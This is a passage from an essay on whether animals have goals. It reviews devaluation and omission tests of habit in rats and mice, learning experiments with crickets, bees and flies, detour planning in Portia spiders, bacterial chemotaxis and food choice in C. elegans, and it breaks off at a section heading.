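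Omission schedules and contingency degradation share this weakness. The animal learns that its action has become useless by doing it and seeing what happens, and a program with stored values can learn the same way, though perhaps more slowly. Devaluation followed by a test without food gives less opportunity for such learning. It is by far the more popular of the two tests, according to Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*.

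The model-free program uses stored values to favor actions that have brought more reward, so it differs slightly from a habit in the older sense, which is a direct link from the lever to the movement with no stored value. Watson and colleagues describe a proposal that such links grow simply because an animal repeats an action often, whatever the action brings. A devaluation test cannot distinguish the two, because the animal would keep pressing the lever in either case.

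### When the test misleads

Passing the test is much easier to interpret than failing it. A rat that stops pressing for a food it now dislikes shows that it knows something about that food. If the rat keeps pressing, it may be acting from habit, but Balleine and Dezfouli point out that it may also be confused or forgetful, or may have trouble combining what it knows with what it wants. Researchers often conclude that an action is a habit because two groups did not differ significantly, but Watson and colleagues note that many animal experiments are too small to support that conclusion. A longer test can also hide the difference between the groups, which is often largest at the start and shrinks as all the animals stop pressing.

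Habits are also surprisingly hard to produce on purpose. Adams's result suggests that enough repetition creates a habit, but rats that learn two actions for two different foods usually stay sensitive to each food's value, even after long training. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn food only while a 30-second tone was playing. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards, they still pressed the lever less once the food had been made unappealing, although around 360 rewards can be enough to create a habit in the ordinary procedure.

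Bouton's explanation is that an animal may stop paying attention to what it is doing once the result is certain. In the 66-session experiment, rats got food on only about half of the tones. When his team arranged for every tone to bring food, the rats did form a habit, while rats that got food on half the tones did not, even though both groups had earned the same number of rewards. An unexpected reward or a move to a different box can also make an old habit goal-directed again, so a rat that fails the test has not necessarily lost its knowledge of what pressing is for.

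Young children can also fail this test. Klossek and colleagues taught 42 children aged three and four to touch two butterflies on a screen, each of which played clips from a different cartoon. Half always saw both butterflies and could choose between them, while the other half saw one at a time. After each child had earned about twenty clips, the researchers made one cartoon boring by showing its three clips five times each. Then both butterflies appeared, but touching them did nothing. The children who had been able to choose now preferred the butterfly for the other cartoon, while the rest showed no such preference.

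By the usual standard, the children in the second group had formed a habit after about twenty rewards. But three-year-olds want to watch cartoons, and these children differed from the first group only in how they had learned the task. This is a good reason to use the test to classify a particular action after particular training, rather than to decide whether a creature has goals.

With adults, the main dispute is over whether the outcome has really lost its value. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues had people press keys for snacks and then eat one of the snacks until they were sick of it. People with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while people with three days kept pressing, much like Adams's rats. Three later studies did not find this effect of training. In two of them, most people kept pressing even after a single day, and the researchers suggested that the task creates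 habits almost at once.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer the simpler explanation that many of those people still wanted the snack, because they knew they could save it for later instead of eating it on the spot. To test this, the researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money. After training, they told participants that one of the two would now reduce their payment.

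Of 107 students, 71 clearly changed their behaviour, and many of the other 36 changed theirs somewhat. Extra training did not produce habits. If anything, it did the opposite, since 40 of the 52 students with three days of practice clearly changed their behaviour, compared with 31 of the 55 with one day. The students who adjusted least also tended to rate the money-losing reward more highly, so some of them had probably misunderstood the instructions. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed data from two of the earlier snack studies, they again found that people whose liking for the snack had fallen less also changed their behaviour less.

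These correlations are fairly weak, between about 0.2 and 0.3, so failed devaluation probably explains only some of the persistence. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) argues that most devaluation is incomplete, even when experimenters use sickness, because an animal can refuse the food before it has learned to loathe it. The paper also suggests that a rat may keep pressing a dead lever for a while to check whether it still gives nothing. To show that an action is a habit, an experimenter therefore needs a separate measurement showing that the animal has stopped wanting the outcome.

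### Habits in mice that cannot move their heads

A recent experiment with mice avoids several of these problems. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) held each mouse's head still and let it press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. They held the head still so that others could later watch single brain cells through a microscope. After initial training, one group spent two days and the other seven on a schedule that made the drink available at unpredictable times, about every thirty seconds.

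To devalue the drink, the researchers let each mouse have as much of it as it wanted for 45 minutes before a ten-minute test without rewards. On another day, the mouse filled up on the other flavour before the test, so it was equally full but not tired of the flavour it had worked for. Mice with two days of training pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, while mice with seven days of training pressed about the same amount in both tests.

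Next came an omission test. The drink now arrived by itself every twenty seconds, but any press restarted the wait, so a mouse could get the most drinks by not pressing. The mice with less training pressed less, while those with more training kept pressing and got fewer drinks. The mice with more training still pressed more than the others in a test the next day.

Manusky and colleagues then gave other mice a drug that quietened part of the *dorsolateral striatum*, a region deep in the brain that earlier research had linked to habits. This made the mice with seven days of training behave like those with two. They pressed less for the flavour they were full of and let the free drinks come. Mice that had the same training and drug, but lacked the genetic change that makes brain cells respond to the drug, did neither.

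This is better evidence of habit than a failed test alone, because confusion or forgetfulness would not explain why switching off part of the brain made the mice act more sensibly. It also suggests that the overtrained mice still knew what the lever did and how much they wanted the drink, but that another process was controlling their actions. If so, an animal can represent a goal and still act in a way that ignores it.

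### How much intelligence does it take to pass?

Having a goal in this sense requires very little intelligence, at least in principle. The model-based program above only has to store two numbers, the chance that a press brings a pellet and the current value of a pellet, and multiply them. It looks one step ahead, using an action and an outcome it already knows. It doesn't have to find a new route to the food or put several steps together, as Lorenz's orang-utan did with the box and the banana. It also doesn't need language or the idea that it might be mistaken.

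To pass the test, a creature must keep its information about what an action leads to separate from its evaluation of the result, so that one can change without the other. A stored value of 0.9 for pressing combines the two, much as Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations both describe the world and direct action. A program that stores only this number could not pass a well-run devaluation test, however much extra training or computing speed it had. Intelligent systems usually have the required organisation, but a very simple system could have it and few other abilities.

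Rats have goals, but they can be slow to update how much they value an outcome. In several experiments, Balleine and Dickinson let rats earn sugar water by pressing a lever, then made them sick once. The next day, the rats pressed the lever as often as ever, unless they had tasted the sugar water again in the meantime and found it disgusting. The sickness seemed to have changed how the drink would taste, but the rats had to taste it again before they wanted it less.

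Robert Rescorla then found that rats could adjust without a second taste, and Balleine and colleagues think that the action's distance from the food explains the difference. They trained sixteen rats to perform two actions in order for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. A day after the sickness, the rats performed the second action less than a control group did, but the first action just as much. In another experiment, a fresh taste of the sugar water reduced the first action as well. It is therefore too simple to say that a rat "no longer wants the sugar water", because for a while that may be true of one of its actions but not another.

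Whether passing the test shows that an animal wants something depends on what else wanting requires. Heyes and Dickinson would say it does if the animal meets both criteria, because its action then depends on a belief about means and a desire for the end. This is close to Carruthers's requirement that separate states combine to produce action. Davidson would not be persuaded, since a rat has no language. Bennett would ask whether the rat also gets food in many other ways and on many other kinds of evidence, which we can learn little about from a single lever in a bare box.

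The rat may also not be reasoning at all. Thinking of pressing might bring the pellet to mind, and if the pellet is now disgusting, the disgust might stop the rat from pressing. Balleine and Dezfouli favour a similar model, in which an action brings its outcome to mind and the value of that outcome then triggers or blocks the movement. Such a process can meet the experimental criteria without anything resembling an argument from premises to a conclusion. Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* argues that there are at least two kinds of purposive action and that no single model fits every case. If so, a rat could act for a purpose without reasoning about it as a person might.

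The two-number program passes the test because it stops pressing as soon as its pellets lose their value. It has a represented goal, but hardly anyone would say that it wanted the pellets, which is a problem for the view that passing is enough to show wanting. To credit the rat with more than a represented goal, we have to point to other things about it, such as its hunger, its disgust, and its many other ways of finding food.

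## Do insects and spiders pass such tests?

A laboratory in Japan has run a version of the devaluation test on crickets, which can learn that a smell signals water. After brief training, crickets that had drunk their fill ignored the smell, but after longer training they went to it anyway. This looks a lot like the behavior of rats that have pressed a lever for a long time, although the cricket experiment tests less than the lever experiment does.

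### Crickets that are no longer thirsty

A cricket goes without water for three days. The experimenter then holds filter paper soaked in peppermint near its antennae for a few seconds and puts a drop of water to its mouth. Brief training consists of four such pairings, five minutes apart. A day later, the cricket walks around an arena with two gauze-covered holes in the floor, one over a source of peppermint and the other over vanilla. The experimenter times how long it spends probing each hole. Untrained crickets prefer vanilla, so a shift towards peppermint is a sign of learning.

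In *Development of behavioural automaticity by extended Pavlovian training in an insect*, Mizunami, Hirohata and colleagues (2019) tested some crickets after letting them drink until they would take no more. Those that had been trained briefly did not respond to the smell they had learned, but those trained with four pairings a day for three days still did.

The difference depends on repeated sessions with long gaps between them, not on the number of pairings. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* (Mizunami, 2021) reports that after twelve pairings in one day, or six a day for two days, the crickets' response depended at least partly on whether they had drunk.

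*Appetitive and aversive social learning with living and dead conspecifics in crickets* reports that drinking water did not change untrained crickets' preferences between smells, or reduce the senses, movement or motivation they needed to respond. The crickets with three days of training support this, because they had drunk just as freely and still went to the peppermint.

Sato, Álvarez and Mizunami (2021), in *Reduction of contextual control of conditioned responses by extended Pavlovian training*, repeated the three-day half of the experiment. They compared crickets trained to associate peppermint with water with ten others that had received peppermint and water at separate times. All the crickets drank their fill before the test. Thirteen trained crickets tested in the light preferred peppermint more than the comparison group did, and so did thirteen tested in the dark. Differences this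 large would occur by chance less than once in 200 experiments. The researchers did not repeat the test with full crickets after brief training, so the evidence for a difference between brief and long training still comes from the 2019 results.

A rat's habits are tied more closely to the place where it learned them than its goal-directed actions are. The crickets in these experiments showed the opposite pattern. After brief training in the light, they responded less in the dark, but after three days of training the lighting made no difference. So even if the crickets had formed a habit, it was not quite the kind that rats form.

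### Thirst as a switch

Octopamine, a chemical that insect nerve cells use to signal, seems to carry information about what water is currently worth to the insect. Just before the test, Mizunami and his colleagues gave crickets a drug that blocks octopamine. Crickets with brief training no longer responded to the smell, while those with three days of training responded as usual.

In Mizunami's model, the smell excites the cells that produce the response, but at first these cells fire only if certain octopamine cells also fire. Being full of water keeps the octopamine cells from firing. Spaced training strengthens the direct connection from smell to response until the smell can trigger the response without the octopamine cells. He warns that the model is conceptual and that these cells have not yet been found in a cricket's brain.

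If the model is right, a briefly trained cricket keeps what the smell signals separate from how much it values water, which it must do to pass a devaluation test.

But the octopamine cells could also be just a switch that thirst turns on. A cricket that responds to peppermint only when thirsty need not represent water, just as an animal with one of Sterelny's drives need not. The mouse experiments addressed this by comparing two flavours of drink. Similarly, crickets could be taught to associate one smell with water and another with food, then allowed to drink. If they ignored only the water smell, a general switch would be a poor explanation. Separate switches for hunger and thirst could still produce that result, so a test with two foods would be better.

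### Bees and flies that learn about sugar

Honeybees stick out their mouthparts when they taste sugar, and they learn to do the same for a smell that has come before sugar a few times. In a 2020 study that Mizunami reviews, Lai and colleagues taught bees to respond to a smell this way, then paired the sugar with bitter quinine. The bees then responded significantly less to the smell, although the experimenters had changed only the sugar.

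This is closer to the rat experiment than filling a cricket with water, because it is meant to spoil the reward without removing the need for it. Bitter substances can make bees ill, though, and an ill bee might respond less to everything. Experimenters also can't easily be sure that the sugar has lost its value. In *Toxic but Drank* (2010), 366 bees learned a smell that meant strong sugar solution. Some of them then received the sugar with quinine or one of two other toxic substances. When the experimenters offered sugar again, every bee still stuck out its mouthparts. Either the sugar was as attractive as ever, or the response to tasting it is too automatic to measure how attractive it is.

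Fruit flies give the best evidence that an insect remembers *which* reward a smell went with. In *Re-exposure to reward re-evaluates related memories*, Warnecke, Schweizer and colleagues (2026) taught flies to associate a smell with sucrose. Three hours later, they gave some of the flies sucrose without the smell for five minutes. Three hours after that, these flies were less drawn to the smell than flies that had not had the extra sucrose. Flies that had learned to associate two smells with sucrose lost interest in both.

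Five minutes with normal fly food had no such effect, so the extra sugar had not just made the flies less hungry. Arabinose, which tastes sweet to flies but has no calories, also had no effect, and neither did sucrose given before the training. A link between a smell and walking towards it contains no information about sucrose, so it is hard to see how exposure to sucrose alone could weaken that link.

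Warnecke and colleagues call this devaluation, but the flies may have valued the sugar as much as before. They had now received sugar without the smell, so the result may be closer to what is called contingency degradation in rats, where free pellets make pressing the lever pointless. Recordings suggest that the flies still remembered their training, since cells that help store the memory still responded differently to the smell that had been paired with sugar and the one that had not.

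### Why a smell is weaker evidence than a lever

All these experiments use Pavlovian learning. The experimenter presented the smell and then the reward, and the insect did nothing to earn it. The insect had no chance to learn that its own actions could produce water or sugar, so its later behaviour can't show that it knows this. These experiments test only one of the two criteria for goal-directed action, sensitivity to value, and Pavlovian responses usually meet that criterion too.

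According to Mizunami, such training may teach an animal to link the smell to an inner representation of the water, or directly to the response. He thinks crickets learn both links, and that the direct one takes over after long training. To his knowledge, nobody has found this change in Pavlovian learning in any other animal, though it is well known in rats trained to press levers.

The crickets had to do something new in the test. They had received their water from a syringe while sitting in a beaker, and now they walked to a hole in the floor and investigated it. Perhaps they were using what they had learned to look for water. Or perhaps a smell that comes before something good becomes attractive, and crickets approach attractive smells, much as Hershberger's chicks approached a food cup even when this drove it away. Hershberger's experiment could be adapted for crickets by supplying water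 only while they keep away from the peppermint. Failure would not mean much, since most of the chicks failed too, but if a cricket learned to stay away in order to drink, it would be hard to argue that it just walks towards good smells.

### Do honeybees have a "wanting" system?

In 1902, the Swiss psychiatrist Auguste Forel wrote that ants have a will. He had watched them struggle against obstacles for hours to reach something whose value they knew, as Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) recount in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*. Fabre had drawn the opposite conclusion from his wasps' persistence. Because persistence can support either conclusion, some biologists have looked for signs of wanting in the brain.

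Neuroscientists use "wanting" for the motivation to seek a reward, and "liking" for the pleasure of getting it. In mammals, different brain systems support the two, and wanting depends on dopamine. Researchers had long associated dopamine in bees with punishment, because blocking it stops a bee from learning that a smell predicts an electric shock.

In *Food wanting is mediated by transient activation of dopaminergic signaling* (2022), Huang, Zhang and colleagues argued that bees also have a dopamine-based wanting system. They measured dopamine in the brains of foraging honeybees at different points in a trip. According to *Des butineuses mobilisées à la dopamine* (2022), a press release from CNRS, the French research organisation involved, dopamine levels were high when a bee left the hive for a food source she knew, before she could see it. Levels fell once she had fed, and rose again when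 she danced back in the hive to direct other bees to the food.

The team also altered the bees' dopamine signals. *When the society dictates food search*, a review by Carvalho da Silva, Bestea and colleagues (2024), reports that blocking these signals reduced foraging. Starving a bee raised her dopamine. Partly fed bees normally respond less to sugar than hungry ones, but extra dopamine restored their response and improved their learning and memory. Martin Giurfa, a neuroscientist who worked on the original experiments, also co-wrote the review.

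CNRS describes the bee's dance as more than an automatic way to pass on distance and direction, because the bee also seems to recall how attractive the food was. But dancing is vigorous, and other researchers had already found high dopamine in dancing bees and linked it to movement and to processing what the bee senses. Movement can't explain the whole pattern, since bees have low dopamine while flying home, but it might still explain the high dopamine during the dance.

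A year later, seven neuroscientists replied in the same journal. In *Comment on "Food wanting is mediated by transient activation of dopaminergic signaling"*, Barron, Fahrbach and colleagues (2023) called the claim exciting but said their concerns needed addressing before people broadly accepted the results or the interpretation. Su and Giurfa (2023) published their answer the same day, in *Response to comment on Food Wanting is Mediated by Transient Activation*. They described the criticism as mainly about how the team had measured dopamine, along with alternative explanations of the data, and stood by their work.

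The disputed method, high-performance liquid chromatography, separates the chemicals in a sample and measures the amount of each. It requires removing the bee's brain, so the rise and fall in dopamine during a trip is a comparison between different bees. The total amount of dopamine in a brain also doesn't show how much the cells are releasing or which cells are releasing it, which matters because Carvalho da Silva and colleagues suggest that separate groups of dopamine cells deal with wanting and with punishment. The drug experiments are more persuasive because they show that changing dopamine signals changes how bees respond to food. They would be more persuasive still if we could rule out that the blocker made the bees less active in general.

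Later work has mostly built on the claim rather than tested it independently. *Role of Long Non-Coding RNAs in Food Wanting of Apis Mellifera* (2025) treats dopamine as the main chemical regulating food wanting in bees and relies on its authors' own previous research for the effect of starvation. A more interesting extension concerns bees that met hornets at a feeder. These bees foraged less and used a "stop signal" to interrupt other bees dancing for that feeder. Carvalho da Silva and colleagues report that dopamine was lower both in the bees that gave the signal and in those that received it, which had not met a hornet themselves.

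If the claim holds up, a bee that receives a stop signal loses some of its motivation without having a bad experience at the feeder. The bee may now value the feeder less. But stop signals serve to stop bees dancing, so the signal could instead lower dopamine and end the dance without changing what the bee expects to find.

### Is that the same as wanting?

*A lnc6100-Mediated ceRNA Network Regulates Dopamine-Dependent Food Wanting in Honeybees* (2026) defines food wanting as an internal state of motivation that drives an animal to seek and obtain food. A want in this report's sense must also combine with beliefs about how to satisfy it. A bee could have strong food wanting by the paper's definition without having any such beliefs, if dopamine simply made her restless and sensitive to the smell of flowers.

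One experiment comes closer to showing the combination. Bees had to choose between returning to a familiar feeder and following dances to an unfamiliar one. Bees given dopamine in their sugar paid more attention to the dances, while those given octopamine paid less and returned to the old feeder. Carvalho da Silva and colleagues suggest that octopamine revives a bee's own memories of reward, while dopamine reflects her motivation, which dances can also arouse. So a motivated bee may fly to different places depending on which information she uses. The experiment doesn't show whether she uses it by combining a desire for nectar with a belief about where it is, as Carruthers thinks.

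Schroeder ties wanting to reward-based learning, so an older experiment is more relevant to his view than the Huang results. Researchers used an electric current to activate a single octopamine cell in a bee's brain just after she had smelled something. She learned to respond to the smell as if it had come with sugar, although she never got any. Bees therefore have the general kind of reward signal that Schroeder's view requires. He would still need evidence that a representation of sugar normally triggers this signal, but a taste on the mouthparts may be enough to trigger it.

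According to pleasure-based theories, an animal must have feelings to have a goal. Bumblebees that have learned to expect sugar at blue but not at green hesitate at turquoise. They fly to it sooner if they have just had an unexpected drop of sugar, and this effect also depends on dopamine. Chittka and colleagues call this an optimism-like state and think such evidence makes it more probable that insects have some form of experience. They also give a good reason for caution. Many animals stop trying to escape after repeated shocks they cannot avoid. This looks like despair, but cockroaches do it even after their heads have been removed.

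### Bees that pull strings

The evidence so far is about whether an insect's behaviour depends on the value of a reward. Another way to look for goals is to test whether the insect understands how its action produces the reward.

A bumblebee can learn to pull a string to drag an artificial flower out from under a small transparent table and drink the sugar water in it. Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks*, ran nine versions of a test in which bees chose between a string attached to a flower and a string with a gap in it. A bee that understands what the string does should ignore the one with the gap.

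| Training | Test | Bees that tried the connected string first | Choices over the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower without a string | Straight strings | 10 of 21 | No preference |
| White string | Straight strings, broken one off to the side | 13 of 18 | 76% connected |
| White string | Straight strings, broken one in line with its flower | 17 of 18 | 79% connected |
| Green string | Strings of a new colour | 7 of 10 | 61% connected |
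| Blue string | Strings of a new colour | 14 of 16 | Mostly connected |
| Tape over the table hides the attached string | Straight strings | 10 of 15 | 82% connected |
| The same tape, and a second table behind the bee | Straight strings | 5 of 10 | Mostly broken |
| White string | Connected string coiled | 11 of 20 | No preference |
| White string | Both strings coiled | 10 of 19 | No preference |

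Bees that had never pulled a string did not distinguish connected strings from broken ones, but trained bees did. In the second version, trained bees spent about 95 seconds trying to pull connected strings and only 14 on broken ones. These results alone might suggest that pulling had taught them what a string is for.

The last three rows suggest a simpler explanation. A bee may remember the picture of a string with a flower on the end from training and look for it in the test. The tape alone did not prevent this, because she could still see the string and flower together once she had pulled them out. The second table covered the string as it came out, and bees trained this way no longer preferred connected strings. Coiling the string also changed the picture without making the string less useful. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bees match images and learn by association, and do not understand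 the string as a means to an end.

They are probably right. Their explanation can account for the oddest result, in which bees trained with both the tape and the second table pulled broken strings more often than connected ones. Those bees had mostly seen string without a flower attached, and a broken string looks more like that. The coiled strings are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because a bee might know that only an attached string will work but be unable to see whether a tangled one is attached.

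Failing the task is also weak evidence about whether an animal has a goal. Dogs and cats fail similar tasks unless trained. New Caledonian crows, which are famous for making tools, seem to rely on watching the food come closer as they pull. When they could not see this, none significantly preferred the connected string. A dog that pulls the wrong string still wants the food but doesn't understand how the string works.

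### Bees that move balls

In 2017, Olli Loukola and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London tested whether bumblebees could learn to move a small ball to the centre of a platform to get sugar water. Some bees first watched another bee do it. This demonstrator always moved the farthest of three balls, because the experimenters had fixed the other two in place. When the observers got their turn, all three balls could move. They usually took the nearest, even when it was a different colour from the one the demonstrator had used.

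An observer that was only copying should have chosen the farthest ball. These bees seem to have learned what the result should be, a ball in the centre, and then reached it with less work. Reaching an end state by a new route is one of Nagel's marks of a goal-directed system.

There are less impressive explanations. A bee looking for sugar at the centre is most likely to bump into the nearest ball. The demonstration may have only drawn her attention to balls and to the centre, and she may have worked out the rest by trial and error. Bumblebees also seem to like balls. Chittka and colleagues describe bees that rolled small balls for long periods with no reward and went out of their way to do it again. The bees did this more when they were young, as other animals do with play.

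A liking for balls cannot fully explain the bees' success, because the demonstrations helped. Bees that had watched another bee learned the task better than bees that had watched a hidden magnet move the ball, and these did better than bees that had seen no demonstration. But the experiment leaves open whether an observer pictures the sugar and works back to the ball, or has come to find a ball in the centre attractive in itself because sugar follows. Either would make her push the nearest ball. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by spoiling the sugar away from the platform and then giving her the balls again.

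### Spiders that plan a detour

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. Like other jumping spiders, they have excellent eyesight, and in the wild they often take a roundabout route to their prey. In the 1990s, Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson began testing whether *Portia* chooses such a route in advance. They put a spider on a raised perch from which it could see its prey and two routes, only one of which led to the prey. To take either route, the spider had to climb down first, and from below it could no longer see the prey. The spiders chose the right route more often than they would have by chance.

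Fiona Cross and Jackson published a larger version in 2016 with fifteen species of spider-eating jumping spiders, including several of *Portia*. Each spider started on top of a tower, where it could see two boxes, one with prey and one without, both too far away to reach by leaping. The tower stood on a platform surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid, and a walkway led from the platform to each box. Once the spider left the tower it could not see the prey, and sometimes it had to walk past the start of the wrong walkway to get to the right one. All fifteen species chose the right walkway significantly more often than the wrong one.

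The carp that swims round a plant towards a worm can manage with two simple tendencies, because it can see the worm all the way. A *Portia* on the platform cannot see its prey. It has to retain information from what it saw on the tower and use it to choose between two walkways, which comes close to the definition of a represented goal.

The spider may retain little information. Tarsitano and Richard Andrew studied where the spiders looked before they set off, and found that two rules described most of it. A spider looking along a walkway, away from the prey, kept looking further along until the walkway ended. If it came to a gap, it turned back towards the prey. These rules led the spider to spend more and more time looking at the complete route, and it then usually headed for the part it had looked at most. So it may leave the tower with only a place to walk to. It would have chosen its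 route by looking, and would not need to think about the prey again until it got there.

Another experiment by Cross and Jackson makes this less likely. They let *Portia africana* see a certain number of prey, take a detour during which the prey were out of view, and then look again, sometimes at a different number. Spiders that had first seen one and then found two behaved differently from spiders that found the same number as before, and several other changes in number also affected behaviour. Changing the size or arrangement of the prey made no detectable difference. The spiders had therefore kept some record of the prey during the detour and compared it with what they found.

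These experiments give the clearest case of planning in such a small animal. They do not test value as the cricket experiments do, because they don't show whether a spider would abandon its detour if it learned halfway that the prey was no longer worth eating. They show that *Portia* can work out where to go. We can assume that it goes there to eat, but only from our general knowledge of hungry predators.

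### Where a minimum could lie

A honeybee has fewer than a million neurons, according to The Conversation's *Why do we want what we like?* (2022), while a rat has around 200 million. If representing a goal requires a minimum level of intelligence, the results from flies and spiders suggest that this minimum is well below a rat's level. The flies' response depended on the particular sugar they had learned about, and the spiders acted on information about prey they could not see. Anyone who places the minimum above insects and spiders would have to explain both results without assuming that the animals represent the outcome.

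Whether these animals show goal-directed action in the stricter experimental sense is much less settled. The cricket, bee and fly experiments tested responses that the animals had not learned as a way of getting anything. The experiments with strings, balls and detours tested actions but did not change the reward's value. Each experiment covered only part of the test used on rats, so the results don't show that insects fail it.

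It is also hard to rank these animals by intelligence. *Portia* can choose a route it has never walked, while bumblebees need training to notice a gap in a string. But bumblebees can learn from watching another bee push a ball, and nothing in the detour experiments suggests that *Portia* could. Anyone who claims that goals require a single minimum level of intelligence has to say which of these abilities counts. Planning seems the most relevant to represented goals, but crickets, which show no sign of planning, change their behaviour when water loses its value.

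String pulling in bumblebees would be a good way to run the whole test. A bee has to pull the string to get the reward, so pulling could be a goal-directed action. Researchers could teach her that a blue string brings one flavour of sugar water and a white string another, make one flavour unpleasant to her while she is away from the strings, and then offer her both strings with nothing attached. If she pulled less on the string for the unpleasant flavour, they could then make the other flavour available whether or not she pulled. If she pulled less on that string too, she would have met the same two criteria as a rat, which has more than a hundred times as many neurons.

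## Can a system with few neurons or none have goals?

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, far fewer than a honeybee. A bacterium and a thermostat have none. Yet biologists describe the worm as choosing its food and the bacterium as seeking it, and engineers talk about what a thermostat is "trying" to do. Some philosophers think these descriptions are literally true, while others think they are only a manner of speaking.

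### A thermostat

A thermostat works by *negative feedback*, because cold switches the boiler on and the boiler's heat then counteracts the cold. With positive feedback, a warm room would turn the boiler up and keep getting hotter.

If you hold a candle under a thermostat's sensor, the boiler stays off while the room freezes, so strictly speaking the thermostat regulates the temperature of its own sensor. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, notes that the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different inputs and outputs, so nothing in the mechanism itself is about rooms or heat. Even in a digital model that stores the number 68, the number represents a temperature only because of how someone connected the device.

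### A bacterium that climbs a gradient

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, swims towards sugars and amino acids even though it cannot steer. It has six to eight stiff filaments called flagella. When these turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that drives the cell forward in a fairly straight "run". When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell "tumbles" on the spot. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, a run lasts about a second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second. In a thin liquid, a tumble turns the cell by an average of 68 degrees.

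To climb towards a higher concentration of food, the cell only has to make its runs longer when things are improving:

1. It runs in whatever direction it happens to be facing.
2. Receptors on its surface bind the food chemical. The more they bind, the less the cell produces of an internal signal that causes tumbling.
3. Enzymes add small chemical tags to the receptors or remove them, which gradually brings the signal back to its usual level. Because this takes time, the number of tags reflects the concentration a few seconds ago.
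4. If the concentration is now higher than it was then, the signal stays low and the run continues. If not, the cell soon tumbles.
5. After tumbling, it runs in a new, random direction.

*Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes the tags as the cell's short-term memory. Suppose the tags match a concentration of 10, and the cell then swims to a place where the concentration is 14. The difference of 4 suppresses tumbling. If the concentration stays at 14 and the tags reduce the remaining difference by half each second, it falls to 2, then 1, then 0.5, and the cell soon tumbles as often as it did at 10. The cell therefore responds to changes in concentration rather than its level, a feature that *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* calls perfect adaptation.

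A small bias is enough for a cell to make progress up a gradient. If it swims at 20 micrometres a second, up the gradient for 1.5 seconds and then down it for 1 second, it ends up 10 micrometres further up. *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* recounts that when Berg and Brown first tracked individual cells, they found that runs up the gradient were longer than usual, while runs down it were about as long as runs with no gradient. The cells seemed to make progress mainly by lengthening runs up the gradient, and much less by shortening runs down it.

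A longer memory would not help much, because the random jostling of water molecules can turn a cell by 90 degrees in ten seconds. Some bacteria can do without this kind of memory. *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* reports that cells crawling on a surface can compare the concentrations at different points along their bodies.

Two older experiments show how little information the swimming bacterium needs. In 1969, Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food, and that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swim towards it. In 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland suddenly mixed cells of a related species into a stronger, uniform solution of an attractant. The cells stopped tumbling for a while and swam smoothly in all directions, although no direction was better than any other.

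The tags record the past concentration, but nothing in this mechanism records where the cell is going or how much food would be enough. The mechanism restores only one quantity to a fixed level, the cell's rate of tumbling.

### A worm that chooses between foods

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long that eats bacteria. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) tested whether the worm's choices are consistent enough to count as maximising *utility*, the economist's word for how much a chooser values what it gets.

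Their test checks for choices that contradict each other. Suppose a shopper has $8 to spend on fruit. On Monday, oranges cost $2 and apples $1, and she buys three oranges and two apples. She could have bought two oranges and three apples for $7, so she seems to prefer the basket she chose. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped, and she spends her $8 on two oranges and three apples, although Monday's basket would now cost only $7. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no stable set of values can explain both purchases.

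The worms chose between two kinds of bacteria, one of which makes them grow faster. A vacuum clamp held each worm at the border between a stream of one food and a stream of the other, so that its head could swing freely between them. For twelve minutes, electrodes counted the contractions of its throat, each of which pumps in some food. These contractions served as money, because a worm could not use the same contraction in both streams. Diluting a food raised its price, since each contraction then brought in fewer bacteria.

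Katzen and colleagues tested seven combinations of food densities. As the better food became relatively denser, the worms used more of their contractions to eat it. When it was dilute enough, they used most of their contractions on the worse food. The average choices were always consistent with each other, whether or not the worms had spent the previous day with both foods.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Katzen and colleagues calculate that a worm choosing at random would have passed the test 87 per cent of the time. Random choice would pass a harder test with eleven combinations only 6 per cent of the time, but the team did not run that test on worms. They predicted, from a curve fitted to the seven results, that worms would pass it at least 98 per cent of the time. Each worm also faced only one combination, so the team found consistency only in group averages, and nobody has shown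 that a single worm chooses consistently.

A very simple rule is also enough to pass. The shopper contradicted herself because she spent three quarters of her money on oranges when they were expensive, but only a quarter when they were cheap. Katzen and colleagues prove that a chooser between two goods cannot contradict itself if the share it spends on a good never falls as that good gets relatively cheaper. A worm could follow this rule just by swinging its head further towards the side that smells better. It pumps at about the same rate in both streams, so how much it eats from each depends on how long its head is there.

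The team also tested whether one type of smell neuron records value. The neuron responded when the worse food replaced the better one, and responded more strongly in worms that had experience of both. But its activity did not track the value of the foods or the utility of what the worms ate. It is also unclear what the worms would be maximising. If they were maximising food intake or growth, they should have fed almost entirely from one stream.

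Still, the worms do more than follow fixed attractions. A day with both foods strengthened their preference for the better one, except in mutants with very little dopamine, even though the mutants had spent just as much of their time on food. *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* reports that worms devalue food that is harder to eat, and that this also depends on dopamine. If dopamine signals reward in worms as it does in mammals, they may have part of what Schroeder requires for desire. Worms usually rank pairs of smells consistently, but there are many exceptions, and *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces irrational choices to processes inside single sensory neurons.

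### Purpose as feedback

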